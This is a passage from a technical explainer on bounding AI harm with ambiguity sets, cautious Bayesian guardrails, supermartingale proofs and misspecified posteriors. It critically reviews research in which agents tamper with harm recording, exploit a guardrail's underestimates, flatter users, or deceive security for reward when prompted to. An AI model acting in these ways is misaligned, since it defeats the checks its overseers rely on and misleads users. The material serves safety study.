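Updating such a set on evidence takes more than applying Bayes' rule to each member. If the gearbox survives the hot hour and each model is updated on that, the worst remaining model is heavy oil, with a 10% risk still to come. This calculation leaves out the earlier risk from light oil, so repeated worst cases can add up to more than any one model allows. The infra-Bayesian update keeps two numbers for each member, the weight of the branch that happened and the value already settled on branches that didn't. For light oil these are 0.9 and 0.10, and for heavy oil 1 and 0. The total risk is then 0.10 + 0.9 × 0 under light oil and 0 + 1 × 0.10 under heavy oil, which is 10% in both cases rather than the 19% that comes from combining the worst cases.

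Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small agent of this kind and tested what it loses by being cautious. The agent repeatedly chose between two options, one of which gave a reward more often. In "risky" worlds, that option also had some chance of losing 1,000. A Bayesian agent assigned a probability to the world being risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent treated the safe and risky worlds as a set.

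When 99% of worlds were risky, a Bayesian agent that had put the chance of a risky world at 1% had a catastrophe rate of 65%. The infra-Bayesian agent's rate was 4%, the same as that of a Bayesian agent with the correct prior. When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent had no catastrophes, while a Bayesian agent with the correct prior had a rate of 1.5%. But the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret, the reward it lost by not following the best policy for its world, was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for that Bayesian agent. The infra-Bayesian agent's set always included both kinds of world, so the experiment didn't test what happens when the true world is outside the set.

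### How wide to make the set

The warehouse guarantee does not apply if a worker runs, because running is not among the behaviours in the set, and the robot might hit someone while obeying its certified policy. The engineer could widen the set to include workers moving at up to 10 metres per second, but the robot would then have to brake whenever a worker was within 11 metres, and in a busy warehouse it might never move. A set that is too wide can rule out every useful policy in this way, or make the bound too weak to be informative. For example, if the 1,000-step machine's p could be as high as one in 1,000, the barrier proof would certify only that the failure probability is at most 100%.

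Delgrange describes a similar difficulty with learning agents. One family of methods keeps every world model that fits the collected data and accepts a new policy only if it is provably better under all of them. These methods need a lot of data and don't scale to general environments.

Walking speed has a physical limit, but it is much harder to say what people might do after reading a persuasive message. In the comments on the post *in response to critiques of guaranteed safe ai*, one reader asks how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology, a set certain to include every way people might react. In the same discussion, a commenter calls the claim that such sets could be both sound and informative "risible". The objection is strongest for systems that talk to people, because a set of reactions wide enough to be safe would probably include some that make almost any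 message dangerous.

An ambiguity set is a weaker assumption than a single model. Anyone who accepts that p is exactly one in a million must also accept that it is at most one in 100,000, but not the reverse. The weaker assumption is also easier to check. Failure-free tests can support an upper limit on p at a stated confidence, although very small limits take very many tests, whereas no amount of testing could establish an exact value. The guarantee is still relative to the set, however. If the engineer had set the upper limit at five in a million, her certificate would have given 0.5%, about half the true figure.

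The guarantee depends on which assumptions the set of models relaxes, as well as how far it relaxes them. The two sensors with the shared power supply each fail once in 1,000 steps. If the engineer doubles the allowed failure rate of each sensor but still treats them as independent, the worst-case failure probability over 1,000 steps is 0.4%, far below the true 9.6%. If she keeps the original rates but drops independence entirely, both sensors might always fail together, and the worst case is 63%. If she instead assumes that at most one in ten of a sensor's failures has a shared cause, the worst case is about 9.6%, and she can check that assumption against the failure logs.

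## Bounding harm with a Bayesian posterior over models

A Bayesian engineer tracks how plausible each model is, which an ambiguity set doesn't record. She starts with a prior, which gives each model a probability before she has seen any data. After collecting data, she multiplies each model's prior probability by the probability of the data under that model. She then rescales the products to add up to 1, which gives the posterior.

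Suppose she considers four values of p for the 1,000-step machine and gives each a prior of 25%. She runs 100,000 test steps and sees no failure.

| Value of p | Posterior | Failure probability over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One in ten million | 43.8% | 0.01% |
| One in a million | 40.0% | 0.1% |
| One in 100,000 | 16.3% | 0.995% |
| One in 10,000 | 0.002% | 9.5% |

The posterior predictive risk is the failure probability averaged over the posterior, here 0.21%. But the true p is one in 100,000, so the real failure probability is 0.995%, almost five times as high. Her data were not unusual, since a machine with that p runs for 100,000 steps without a failure 37% of the time.

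The average would be right for a large population of machines whose values of p were spread evenly over the four rows. Of the machines that passed the same test, 0.21% would fail in their next 1,000 steps. But the engineer has one machine, and 84% of her posterior is on values of p that are too low.

### The committee with one correct member

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a committee of wise people. The members' theories of the world all fit the data equally well, and one unknown member's theory is correct. Averaging their predictions of harm gives each member an equal vote, so the result can be far too low if the correct member is in the minority. The highest prediction on the committee is always a safe upper bound, because the correct member's prediction can't exceed it.

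A set of models that includes every conceivable one will include one that predicts disaster whatever anyone does. The cautious bound therefore considers only models that are still plausible under the posterior, and takes the highest failure probability that any of them gives. In the engineer's table, the last row has a posterior of 0.002%. If she leaves it out, the cautious bound is 0.995%, which is exactly right. Bengio and colleagues prove theorems about how implausible a model has to be before she can safely leave it out.

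The bound is meant for a guardrail, a run-time check that blocks an action when its estimated probability of harm is too high. The guardrail evaluates one action at a time, so nobody has to prove in advance that the whole system is safe.

### Independent data

The first result covers data drawn independently from one fixed distribution. The list of theories may be countably infinite, and each theory must describe a different distribution. The theorem also assumes realizability, meaning that the true theory is on the list and has a positive prior. Under these assumptions, with probability 1, the posterior of the true theory tends to 1 as data accumulate, so from some point on it is higher than that of any other theory.

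Write wᵢ for the posterior of theory i and hᵢ for the probability of harm that it gives to a proposed action, with w\* and h\* for the true theory. The rule is to find the theory c with the largest product wᵢhᵢ and use its harm probability as the bound. Once the true theory has the highest posterior,

w\*h_c ≥ w_c h_c ≥ w\*h\*.

The first inequality holds because w\* is at least w_c, and the second because c has the largest product. Dividing by w\* gives h_c ≥ h\*, so the cautious theory's harm probability is at least the true one.

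For the engineer's machine, the product is largest for p = one in 100,000, and the bound is again 0.995%. The rule works here before the true theory has the highest posterior, though the theorem does not guarantee this.

The theorem doesn't specify when the guarantee begins. Bengio and colleagues note that the log odds of the true theory over a rival grow at a constant average rate. For the machine, this rate is so low that the odds against the rival theory p = one in a million take about 330,000 test steps to go from even to 100 to 1. By the time the posterior has settled on the truth, the plain average is also close to the true risk, so the cautious rule matters most in the period that the theorem doesn't cover. An agent's observations also depend on its own earlier actions, so they are rarely independent.

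### Dependent data

In the second result, a theory assigns probabilities to whole sequences of observations, and each observation can depend on all earlier ones. In this setting, the posterior of the true theory may never approach 1. For example, if two theories disagree only about the first observation, no later evidence can separate them. But the posterior of the true theory is unlikely to fall far below its prior.

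The proof follows the quantity W = 1/w\*, which rises when the data count against the true theory. Let Pᵢ(z) be the probability that theory i gives to the next observation z, and P\*(z) the true probability. By Bayes' rule, the new value of W after observing z is

W′ = Σᵢ wᵢPᵢ(z) / (w\*P\*(z)).

To find its average, multiply by P\*(z) and add up over all the observations that the true theory allows. P\*(z) cancels, which leaves

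E[W′] ≤ Σᵢ wᵢ Σ_z Pᵢ(z) / w\* = 1/w\* = W.

The final steps hold because each theory's probabilities add up to 1, as do the posterior weights. So W never rises on average, which makes it a supermartingale, like the combined danger score in the barrier proof.

The stopping argument from that proof also bounds the probability that W ever reaches a given multiple of its starting value. If we stop when W first reaches 20 times its starting value, its expected value is still no more than its starting value, so the probability that it ever gets that high is at most 5%. This is Ville's inequality, which *On Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Processes via Universal Gambling Strategies* (2022) describes as a version of Markov's inequality that holds over the whole sequence at once. Bengio and colleagues compare W to a share price. If a share that never rises on average had more than a 5% chance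 of increasing twentyfold, an investor could expect to profit by buying it and waiting for that increase.

With 1/δ in place of 20, the result is

P(the posterior of the true theory ever falls below δ × its prior) ≤ δ.

Here δ is the permitted chance that the bound fails, and it plays the role that α played for sampled disturbances.

No general argument can improve this bound much. Suppose the true theory has a prior of 1% and gives a particular first observation a probability of 5%, while its only rival gives that observation a probability of 100%, and the two agree about everything afterwards. The observation occurs in 5% of runs. When it does, the true theory's posterior falls to about 0.05%, a twentieth of its prior, and stays there.

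### Which theories stay in the set

The simplest way to use this result is to divide by the lowest likely value of w\*, which is δ times the prior of the true theory. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true harm probability is at most the largest product wᵢhᵢ divided by this value. The bound is usually too loose to be useful. With 1,024 theories equally likely a priori and δ at 5%, the division multiplies the product by 20,480. A theory with a 1% posterior that gives the action a 1% chance of harm would push the bound above 200%.

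The stronger result uses a set of plausible theories. Rank the theories by posterior, and keep a theory if its posterior is at least α times the total posterior of itself and all the theories ranked above it. This total is at most 1, so any theory with a posterior of at least α stays in. If α is less than δ times the prior of the truth, the true theory therefore stays in the set at every time with probability at least 1 − δ. Whenever it is in the set,

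h\* ≤ the highest hᵢ of any theory in the set.

With 1,024 equally likely theories and δ at 5%, α has to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 1 in 20,000. At the start, each theory has a posterior of about 1 in 1,000, so all 1,024 are in the set and the cautious bound is the worst case over all of them. A theory drops out only when its posterior is less than about 1/20,000 of the combined posterior of that theory and those ranked above it.

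If each observation halves a wrong theory's odds against the truth, the theory drops out after about 15 observations. With δ at 0.1%, α falls to about one in a million, and the theory drops out after about 20. Greater confidence therefore takes few extra observations when wrong theories make clearly different predictions. When they predict almost the same data, as the four values of p do, each halving of the odds takes tens of thousands of steps.

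The set is finite even if the list of theories is infinite, but it can be large. If α = 1/20,480 and the leading theory has half the posterior probability, the set could contain about 14,000 theories.

Keeping unlikely theories can be useful when the data can't distinguish them from the truth. Bengio and colleagues consider one theory that predicts harm and another that predicts *recorded* harm. The two agree as long as the recording works, so the ratio of their posteriors doesn't change during that time. A small enough α keeps both in the set. If the first theory counts tampering with the recording as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper, even if the second theory has most of the posterior.

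### What the 95% refers to

The probability 1 − δ is over the sequences of observations that the true theory could have produced, with the true theory held fixed. The 95% in a guarantee of this kind is therefore a confidence level, in the sense used earlier for test data, even though computing the bound uses a Bayesian posterior.

The bound holds at all times at once, so a guardrail can check it before every action and the engineer can stop whenever she likes without weakening the guarantee. But the harm probability inside it refers to one action. If the guardrail allows an action only when the cautious bound is at most C, then

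P(harm within n actions) ≤ δ + nC.

Setting δ to 0.05% and the threshold C to one in two million would limit the total risk to 0.1% over 1,000 actions. With δ at 5%, this formula can't guarantee a total risk below 5%, however small C is.

### When the truth has a tiny prior

Setting α requires knowing the prior of the true theory, which nobody does because nobody knows which theory is true. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), the source of the ranked set, recommends an α a few orders of magnitude below that prior and acknowledges that programmers will have to estimate it. The paper's example of a very general list contains every program that could describe the process, with a prior that halves for each extra bit of program length. If the true program is 1,000 bits long, its prior is about 10⁻³⁰¹, and α has to be about 10⁻³⁰³ for a δ of 5%.

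At that level the set excludes almost nothing that fits the data. Adding a clause to the true program that makes it predict a catastrophe from the next action gives a new theory that also fits the data. If the clause takes 50 bits, the new theory has about 10⁻¹⁵ of the true theory's posterior, which is far above α. The cautious bound is then 100%, and the guardrail blocks the action. If the action goes ahead anyway and nothing happens, the data refute that theory, but there is always another that predicts a catastrophe from the following action, so more data do not help.

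Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, show how to avoid estimating the prior. They discard a theory once its posterior falls below δ times its own prior. By the same supermartingale argument, the true theory is never discarded, with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever its prior. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses a test of the same kind to find which transition probabilities remain compatible with observed data. But a theory that predicts the data as well as the true theory has the same ratio of posterior to prior, so this test does not discard the catastrophe clause either.

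Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among their open problems. One possible remedy is to let the agent defer to a mentor. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that plans for the worst model in a plausible set and defers to its mentor less and less often as it learns.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tested a related idea with a learner that imitates a travel agent's restaurant recommendations. The learner gives each possible recommendation the lowest probability that any plausible theory assigns it, and asks the travel agent for help with the remaining probability. It had about half a million theories and an α of 10⁻¹⁴, far below the one in half a million that each theory would get under an even prior. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, about 12,000 of which called for a recommendation, it asked for help about 487 times per run,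 and no client quit. Such a small α was workable because the theories made clearly different predictions and help was available.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a small problem in which they could compute the posterior exactly. An agent repeatedly chooses one of ten arms, as on a row of slot machines, and knows which of ten features each arm has. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features add to the reward. The reward is the number of those features that the chosen arm has, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each of the 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible lists is a theory, and the agent starts with equal credence in each.

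If a reward exceeds a fixed limit, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The limit is about the average reward of the best arm in a typical episode, so the most profitable arms are also the most dangerous. An episode lasts at most 25 steps, and it also ends if the guardrail rejects every arm. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes for each setting and compared four guardrails, each of which rejects an arm if its estimate of the harm probability is above a threshold C:

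- a "cheating" guardrail that knows the true theory;
- one that uses the posterior predictive risk;
- one that uses the cautious theory from the result for independent data, although the data here are not independent;
- one that uses the highest harm probability in the ranked set, for various values of α.

With the cheating guardrail, the agent almost never died when the threshold C was small but often died when C was 0.1. A 10% risk at each of 25 steps adds up to a 93% chance of an explosion, so even perfect knowledge of the risk doesn't prevent deaths if the threshold is too high. With the posterior predictive guardrail, the agent never died at small C but often died at larger C, and it generally earned less than with the cheating guardrail.

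The results for the ranked set depended strongly on α. When α was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every arm even at larger values of C, so the agent rarely died and earned little. The guardrail for independent data was about as conservative. When α was close to 1, the guardrail rarely rejected an arm and the agent died often. The agent also earned more reward, but at C = 0.1 early deaths began to cancel the gain. At intermediate values of α, the results were similar to those of the posterior predictive guardrail, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

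The experiment's design favoured the posterior predictive guardrail. The researchers drew a new hidden list uniformly at random for every episode, which matched the agent's prior, so the average over theories was the right average for the population of episodes. A cautious bound is more useful when there is one world and the true theory may be one that the prior treats as unlikely.

They also measured how often the cautious bound was at least as high as the true harm probability, using an agent that chose arms at random and could not die. The theorem guarantees a frequency of at least 1 − 1,024α, which is 95% when α is 1/20,480 and falls to zero when α reaches 1/1,024. For larger α, the observed frequency was well above the guarantee, which might suggest that a larger α is safe in practice.

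But the high frequency came mostly from the less dangerous arms. For arms with a true harm probability of 50%, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low. A guardrail can therefore be conservative for most actions and still underestimate the risk of the most dangerous ones. One likely reason is that the most dangerous arms have unusually high true rewards, so a mistake about the hidden list is more likely to lower the estimated reward than to raise it.

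Language model agents show a similar trade-off with a different kind of predictor. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) reports that giving world-model predictions more influence over a guardrail did not consistently improve safety and could reduce the number of tasks the agents completed. Blocking every action can also be unsafe. The bandit's episode ends harmlessly when the guardrail rejects every arm, but a drone in flight needs a safe default action, as *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) also notes.

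For larger systems, nobody can list all the theories, so a neural network would have to estimate the posterior and find the cautious theory. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio argues that such estimates can approach the true posterior as computing power grows, even without unlimited data. The paper lists the network's remaining errors as another open problem. An agent might learn to propose actions whose risk the network underestimates, which would be another case of model exploitation.

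### Certificates for learned dynamics

Control engineers have also combined posteriors with proofs that produce certificates. In *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2023) certify the probability that a controller brings a system to a target without entering an unsafe region. They learn the system's dynamics from data with a Bayesian neural network, which has a posterior over its weights instead of a fixed value for each.

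The calculation works backwards from the end of the run, as in robust value iteration.

(1) At the horizon, the target region has value 1 and every other region has value 0.

(2) For each small region of states one step earlier, the algorithm samples weights from the posterior and draws a small box around each sample. It then checks whether, under every set of weights in the box, every state in the region leads only to states with a value of at least v.

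(3) The region's new value is v times the total posterior probability of the boxes that pass the check, with a small reduction for noise. If v is 0.8 and the passing boxes hold 90% of the posterior, the new value is just under 0.72.

(4) The algorithm repeats (2) and (3) for each earlier step.

The final number is a lower bound on the probability of success, averaged over both the random noise and the posterior over weights. This average is a posterior predictive probability, so the probability of success under the actual dynamics could be lower than the average, as in the committee example.

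Wicker and colleagues point out that their model draws new weights from the posterior at every step, whereas the real system has the same dynamics throughout. Suppose a drone drifts one metre per step between walls 25 metres away on either side, and the engineer thinks that left and right are equally likely. With a new draw at every step, the drifts mostly cancel, and the estimated chance of hitting a wall within 50 steps is only about 0.06%. In reality the drift always has the same direction, so without a correction the drone is certain to hit a wall after 25 steps. In other problems, redrawing the weights makes the estimate too pessimistic.

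Wicker and colleagues tested the method on a simulated vehicle that has to steer around obstacles. In one layout, a controller trained in the usual way had an average certified success probability of 21% over all states, and 79% of its simulated runs succeeded. When they instead chose the actions that maximised the certified bound, the average bound rose to 79%, and 94% of the simulated runs succeeded.

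The method of computing the posterior also changed the certificate. These results used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that approaches the exact posterior if it runs long enough. With variational inference, a faster approximation, the average bound for the conventionally trained controller was 40% instead of 21%. Part of the increase may reflect a better controller, since 83% of its simulated runs succeeded. But Wicker and colleagues attribute the increase to variational inference's tendency to understate uncertainty, and its estimates of uncertainty about the dynamics were 5 to 10 times lower. Each bound is valid only for the posterior that produced it, so an overconfident approximation can raise the certified probability of success without making the vehicle safer.

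## What happens to the posterior when no model in it is true

The guarantees for the cautious bound assume that the true theory is on the guardrail's list. For a machine with one unknown number, an engineer can make this plausible by listing many possible values. A list of theories about a hospital or a power grid will almost certainly omit the true theory. Bayes' rule still produces a posterior when the true theory is missing, and more data can make that posterior worse.

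### The closest theory wins

Each observation multiplies the odds between two theories by the ratio of the probabilities they gave it. The relative entropy of theory i, also called its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, is the average

KL(i) = E[ln(P\*(z) / Pᵢ(z))],

where z comes from the true process, P\*(z) is its true probability and Pᵢ(z) the probability under theory i. Its unit is the nat, and a lead of one nat means odds of about 2.7 to 1. P\* cancels when we compare two theories, so after n independent observations the log odds of i over j have changed by n × (KL(j) − KL(i)) on average. The posterior therefore moves towards the theory with the lowest relative entropy, whether or not that theory is true.

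Robert Berk proved a result of this kind in 1966, and *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extended it to very large families of models. The extension assumes independent draws from one distribution, a prior with enough weight near the closest model, and a limit on the family's complexity. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples in which prior weight near the closest model is not enough by itself.

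Suppose the 1,000-step machine fails three times in a million steps, but the engineer's list contains only the four values from one in ten million to one in 10,000. The closest by relative entropy is one in a million, at about 1.3 millionths of a nat per step, against 3.4 millionths for one in 100,000. With δ at 5%, the ranked set will usually keep one in 100,000 for about the first two million steps, and the cautious bound will stay above the true failure probability. After that, one in 100,000 drops out, and the bound over 1,000 steps falls to 0.1%, a third of the true 0.3%.

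### Intervals that are too narrow

Suppose the engineer estimates the average number of sensor faults per test run, and her model treats faults as independent when they really come in bursts of ten. With enough runs, her estimate will approach the true average, but she has only a tenth as many independent events as the model assumes, so her posterior is too narrow by a factor of √10, about 3.2. A 95% interval from it contains the true average only about 46% of the time, no matter how many runs she adds.

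In general, as the number of observations n grows, the posterior's variance approaches D⁻¹/n, where D measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves around its peak. Bochkina's review, *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (2022), explains that the variance of the estimate approaches D⁻¹VD⁻¹/n, where V measures how much the slope of the log-likelihood varies between observations. The two variances agree if the model is right, because then V equals D. If it is wrong, *Variational bagging* (2025) notes, one should not in general expect the posterior's intervals to have their stated coverage. They can be too narrow or too wide, as *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) points out. The engineer's posterior would be too wide if the faults were evenly spaced instead of coming in bursts.

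Some quantities can be estimated correctly even with a wrong model. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that a regression which assumes normally distributed errors can still learn the right curve when the errors have another shape. But a failure probability usually depends on the tail of the distribution. Suppose a part breaks when the load exceeds its average by four standard deviations. Under the closest normal distribution, the probability of this is about 0.003%. If the loads follow a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, the probability is about 0.17%, more than 50 times as high. More data will not bring the normal model's estimate closer to that figure.

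### The step of the proof that fails

The proof for dependent data followed W, one divided by the posterior of the true theory, and showed that W never rises on average. If the truth is not on the list, we can try the same proof with the closest theory, A. For the next observation z, the average of the new W is

E[W′] = W × Σᵢ wᵢ E[Pᵢ(z) / P_A(z)],

where wᵢ is the posterior of theory i. When A is the truth, P_A(z) cancels against the true probability of z, so each average ratio is at most 1. Otherwise nothing cancels, and a ratio can exceed 1.

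Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and a list of only two theories, which might put the chance of heads at 60% and 40%. The average ratio is then 0.5 × (0.4/0.6) + 0.5 × (0.6/0.4), or 1.083, so at even odds W rises by about 4% per flip on average. The two theories are equally close to the truth, so the log odds between them follow a random walk. After 10,000 flips, there is about an even chance that one theory leads the other by more than 500 billion to one. For any δ above zero, each theory's posterior will at some time fall below δ times its prior with probability 1, whereas the theorem would limit this probability to δ for a true theory.

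If the 60% theory predicts that an action is safe and the 40% theory predicts harm, a guardrail that drops whichever theory has a much lower posterior probability will sometimes allow the action and sometimes block it, even though the coin hasn't changed.

The proof does work for the closest theory, A, if every average ratio is at most 1. This holds when no mixture of A with another theory on the list predicts better than A alone. Mixing a small share λ of theory i into A improves the average log score by about λ × (E[Pᵢ/P_A] − 1), so an average ratio above 1 would mean that some mixture beats A. Bochkina reports simulations in which mixtures did predict better, and the posterior failed to concentrate on the closest single model. For dependent data, the condition has to hold after every possible history. If it does, the closest theory stays in the ranked set with probability at least 1 −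 δ, and the cautious bound is at least as high as *that theory's* harm probability.

### Close overall, wrong about failures

Bengio and colleagues remark, without proof, that their convergence result for independent data can be adapted when no theory under consideration is true, so that the total posterior of the theories with the lowest relative entropy tends to 1. The averaging argument above proves this for a finite list of theories, while an infinite list needs conditions like those of Kleijn and van der Vaart. Bengio and colleagues don't claim that their harm bound still holds in this case.

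The theory that is closest to the truth overall can be badly wrong about a rare event. Suppose a machine fails once in 100,000 steps, and a sensor on it reads "warm" in half of all steps, independently of failures. There are two candidate theories, with equal priors.

| | Probability of failure | Probability of "warm" | Relative entropy per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1 in 100,000 | 50% | 0 |
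| Theory A | 1 in 100,000 | 52.2% | 0.001 nats |
| Theory B | 1 in a million | 50% | 0.000014 nats |

Model A has the right failure rate but is slightly wrong about something that happens all the time. Model B's failure rate is a tenth of the true one, but failures are so rare that this error barely lowers its likelihood. B's log-likelihood rises relative to A's by an average of about 0.00099 nats per step, so after 100,000 steps its expected lead is about 99 nats, or odds of roughly 10⁴³ to 1. Chance shifts this lead by about 14 nats in a typical run, far too little to put A ahead.

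The ranked set drops A long before that. With δ at 5%, α must be just below 2.5%, and A falls below that threshold after about 3,700 steps on average. By then, the machine has not failed in most runs. Lowering δ to 0.1% delays the drop only to about 7,700 steps. Once A is dropped, the cautious bound on the probability of failure at the next step is one in a million, a tenth of the true value.

Failures are too rare to restore A's posterior probability. Each failure multiplies A's odds by ten, a gain of 2.3 nats, but the sensor readings lower A's log odds by 0.001 nats per step. The machine would have to fail about every 2,300 steps to offset that loss, and it fails every 100,000.

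The proof of the harm bound for independent data still works if B replaces the true theory. But it then shows only that the cautious theory's harm probability is at least B's, which does not bound the actual probability of harm.

### Whether any bound survives

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a draft essay that the forum LessWrong rejected, claims that "Misspecification voids the guarantee entirely", with no graceful degradation. This is true of the theorem, which guarantees nothing once its assumption fails. But other arguments give weaker bounds in some cases of misspecification.

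The simplest guarantee uses the coupling argument from the discussion of per-step model error. Suppose some theory on the list is within ε of the truth at every step. If that theory were true, it would stay in the ranked set with probability at least 1 − δ. Replacing it with the real process changes the probability of any event in the first n observations by at most nε. So, with probability at least 1 − δ − nε, the true harm probability stays below the cautious bound plus ε throughout those observations. If ε is one in ten million, 100,000 observations lower the guaranteed probability by only one percentage point. However, nε grows with every observation the guardrail learns from, so the guarantee eventually becomes empty. For theory A, which is off by 2.2 percentage points on the sensor, that would happen after about 45 observations.

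Relative entropy also limits how wrong the closest theory can be about harm, provided that the data record harm. Let κ be the theory's relative entropy per observation, h\* the true probability of harm and h the theory's. The mistake about harm alone can't cost more than the whole, which gives

h\* ln(h\*/h) − h\* + h ≤ κ.

If a harm has a true probability h\* of 10% and κ is 0.001, h must be at least about 8.7%. If h\* is one in 100,000, the same κ allows h to be up to about 10⁴⁴ times smaller than h\*. The inequality implies that h\* is at most κ or 7.4h, whichever is larger. For theory B, this limit is 14 in a million, a little above the true probability of ten in a million.

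An engineer who knew κ could correct the bound, but the posterior does not measure κ, because it compares theories only with one another and not with P\*. A theory can have 99.9% of the posterior and still have a large κ. Also, κ is an average over the kind of data already used to compare the theories, and an agent may propose an action unlike anything in that data.

A list on which every theory overestimates harm gives a valid bound whatever the posterior does, at the price of blocking many harmless actions.

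### Possible remedies

**Tempering.** A tempered posterior raises each theory's likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1 before multiplying by the prior, which multiplies every change in the log odds by η. Setting η to 0.1 gives the posterior the right width in the example with bursts of faults. Bochkina also gives a condition under which the posterior settles on the closest single model, namely that E[(Pᵢ/P_A)^η] is at most 1 for every theory i. The supermartingale proof needs exactly this condition when the posterior is tempered. But no positive η satisfies it in the two-coin example, because the coins are equally close to the truth.

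Statisticians sometimes call such posteriors "safe", which refers to learning from a wrong model, not to preventing harm. In the machine example, an η of 0.1 delays the loss of theory A from about 3,700 steps to about 37,000. The posterior still comes to favor B, and the restored proof applies to B.

The engineer could add a catch-all theory that amounts to "none of the above" and give it a harm probability of 100%. Bayes' rule then requires a probability for each observation under that theory. If the catch-all gives every observation 1% less probability than the leading theory does, it falls ten nats behind in 1,000 steps, and the guardrail soon drops it. If it matches the leading theory, it never leaves the set, and the guardrail blocks every action. She could also fix its weight by hand at one in 1,000 and use the average harm probability across theories, but this adds about 0.1 percentage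 points to the estimate for every action, safe or dangerous.

Bochkina describes Gibbs posteriors, which replace the log-likelihood with any loss function the user chooses. The engineer could multiply the loss from failure predictions by some factor so that mistakes about the sensor matter less. In the example, the factor has to be above about 71 for theory A to come out ahead on average. With a factor of 100, the result depends on a handful of failures. If the machine gets through 100,000 steps without a failure, which happens 37% of the time, A is behind by about 190 nats, and if it fails once, A is ahead by about 40.

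She also needs to know roughly how large the irrelevant errors are to choose the factor. The exponential of a general loss doesn't sum to 1 over the possible observations, as the probabilities in the supermartingale proof must, so the δ of the original theorem doesn't carry over.

A partial theory that predicts only failures makes no predictions about the sensor, so it can't lose posterior weight for getting the sensor wrong. If the candidate failure rates include the true rate, one in 100,000, the original theorem applies to them. Bengio and colleagues list bounds for partial explanations as an open problem, and they hope such bounds could remove the need for a prior that gives positive weight to a correct model of everything.

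This looks like the most promising of the four, because it removes the cause of the problem in the example. But someone has to decide correctly what to leave out. If heat causes failures and the machine moves to a hotter room, a single failure rate no longer describes it, and the engineer has discarded the reading that would have let her notice.

### Agents that learn from their own actions

So far, the posterior hasn't influenced the data, but when an agent acts on a wrong model, its actions affect which data it sees. Economists Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo introduced Berk–Nash equilibrium in 2016 to describe where such learning can settle. An action is an equilibrium if it is the best choice under the beliefs that best fit the data produced by that action, with fit measured by relative entropy.

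Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, apply the idea to AI agents. In their model of sycophancy, an agent can agree with a user's mistake or correct it, and the user then approves or doesn't. The agent's own model of users has one parameter, θ. In it, users approve of agreement with probability θ and of correction with probability 1 − θ, so it can't represent a user who likes both.

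Suppose users approve of agreement 70% of the time and of correction 90% of the time. An agent that always agrees sees 70% approval, sets θ to 0.7, infers that correction would get 30%, and keeps agreeing. An agent that always corrects sees 90% approval, infers that agreement would get 10%, and keeps correcting. Both behaviors are equilibria, although correction is better. If the true approval rates are 30% and 40%, each action makes the other look better, and the agent alternates. Only correction can persist if users approve of it more than half the time and of agreement less than half the time.

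The theorem that long-run behaviour must take this form assumes a stationary environment, an agent whose actions become optimal given its beliefs, and beliefs that settle on the closest models for the actions taken so far. Xu and colleagues call the familiar failures of language models "structural necessities", but they are necessary only for an agent with this one-parameter model, and the theory doesn't establish that language models have it. Part of the trap comes from a lack of exploration, since an agent that had two separate parameters but always agreed with users would also never learn how they respond to correction.

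The same loop affects a guardrail. If a wrong theory predicts that a harmless action is dangerous, the guardrail blocks the action and never collects the data that would refute the theory. When the guardrail instead allows a dangerous action because a theory wrongly predicts it is safe, any resulting accidents are evidence against that theory.

Xu and colleagues also tested six language models, including GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. In the sycophancy experiment, a model chose at each of 50 steps whether to agree with the user or correct them, and its prompt contained the ten most recent choices and rewards. The results broadly matched the predictions. Models mostly corrected users when only correction earned a high reward, and they switched most often when neither action did. But an agent that repeats an action after a reward and changes it after a failure would behave in much the same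 way without any false model of users. A ten-step memory is also too short for beliefs to settle as the theorem requires.

In the second experiment, an honest action earned 10 points. A deceptive action earned 100 points, or lost 100 if security caught the agent, so deception has the higher expected score only if the chance of being caught is below 45%. "Overconfident" agents deceived almost every time, even when security always caught them, and "pessimistic" agents almost never did, even when it never caught them. Xu and colleagues had written these beliefs into the prompts. They told the overconfident agent that the risk was below 10% and that "you rarely update this belief, even after failures". They present the results as confirmation that an agent's prior beliefs determine whether it is safe, but the experiment shows that the models followed their instructions and provides no evidence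 about the beliefs that models acquire in training.

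## How guaranteed-safe AI proposals treat errors in the world model

Every guarantee so far has required someone to supply a model, or a collection of models, that contains the truth or comes close to it. Guaranteed-safe AI needs such a model for whatever part of the world an AI system can affect, and the size of that part depends on the task. In one example from Dalrymple and colleagues, an AI system translates programs from C to Rust, and its world model describes only the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. In another, a "climate agent" designs geoengineering schemes and needs a model of the climate.

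Besides the world model, the framework has a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects, and a verifier, which produces the quantitative guarantee. The AI system can be a neural network that nobody knows how to interpret.

### The definition in words and in symbols

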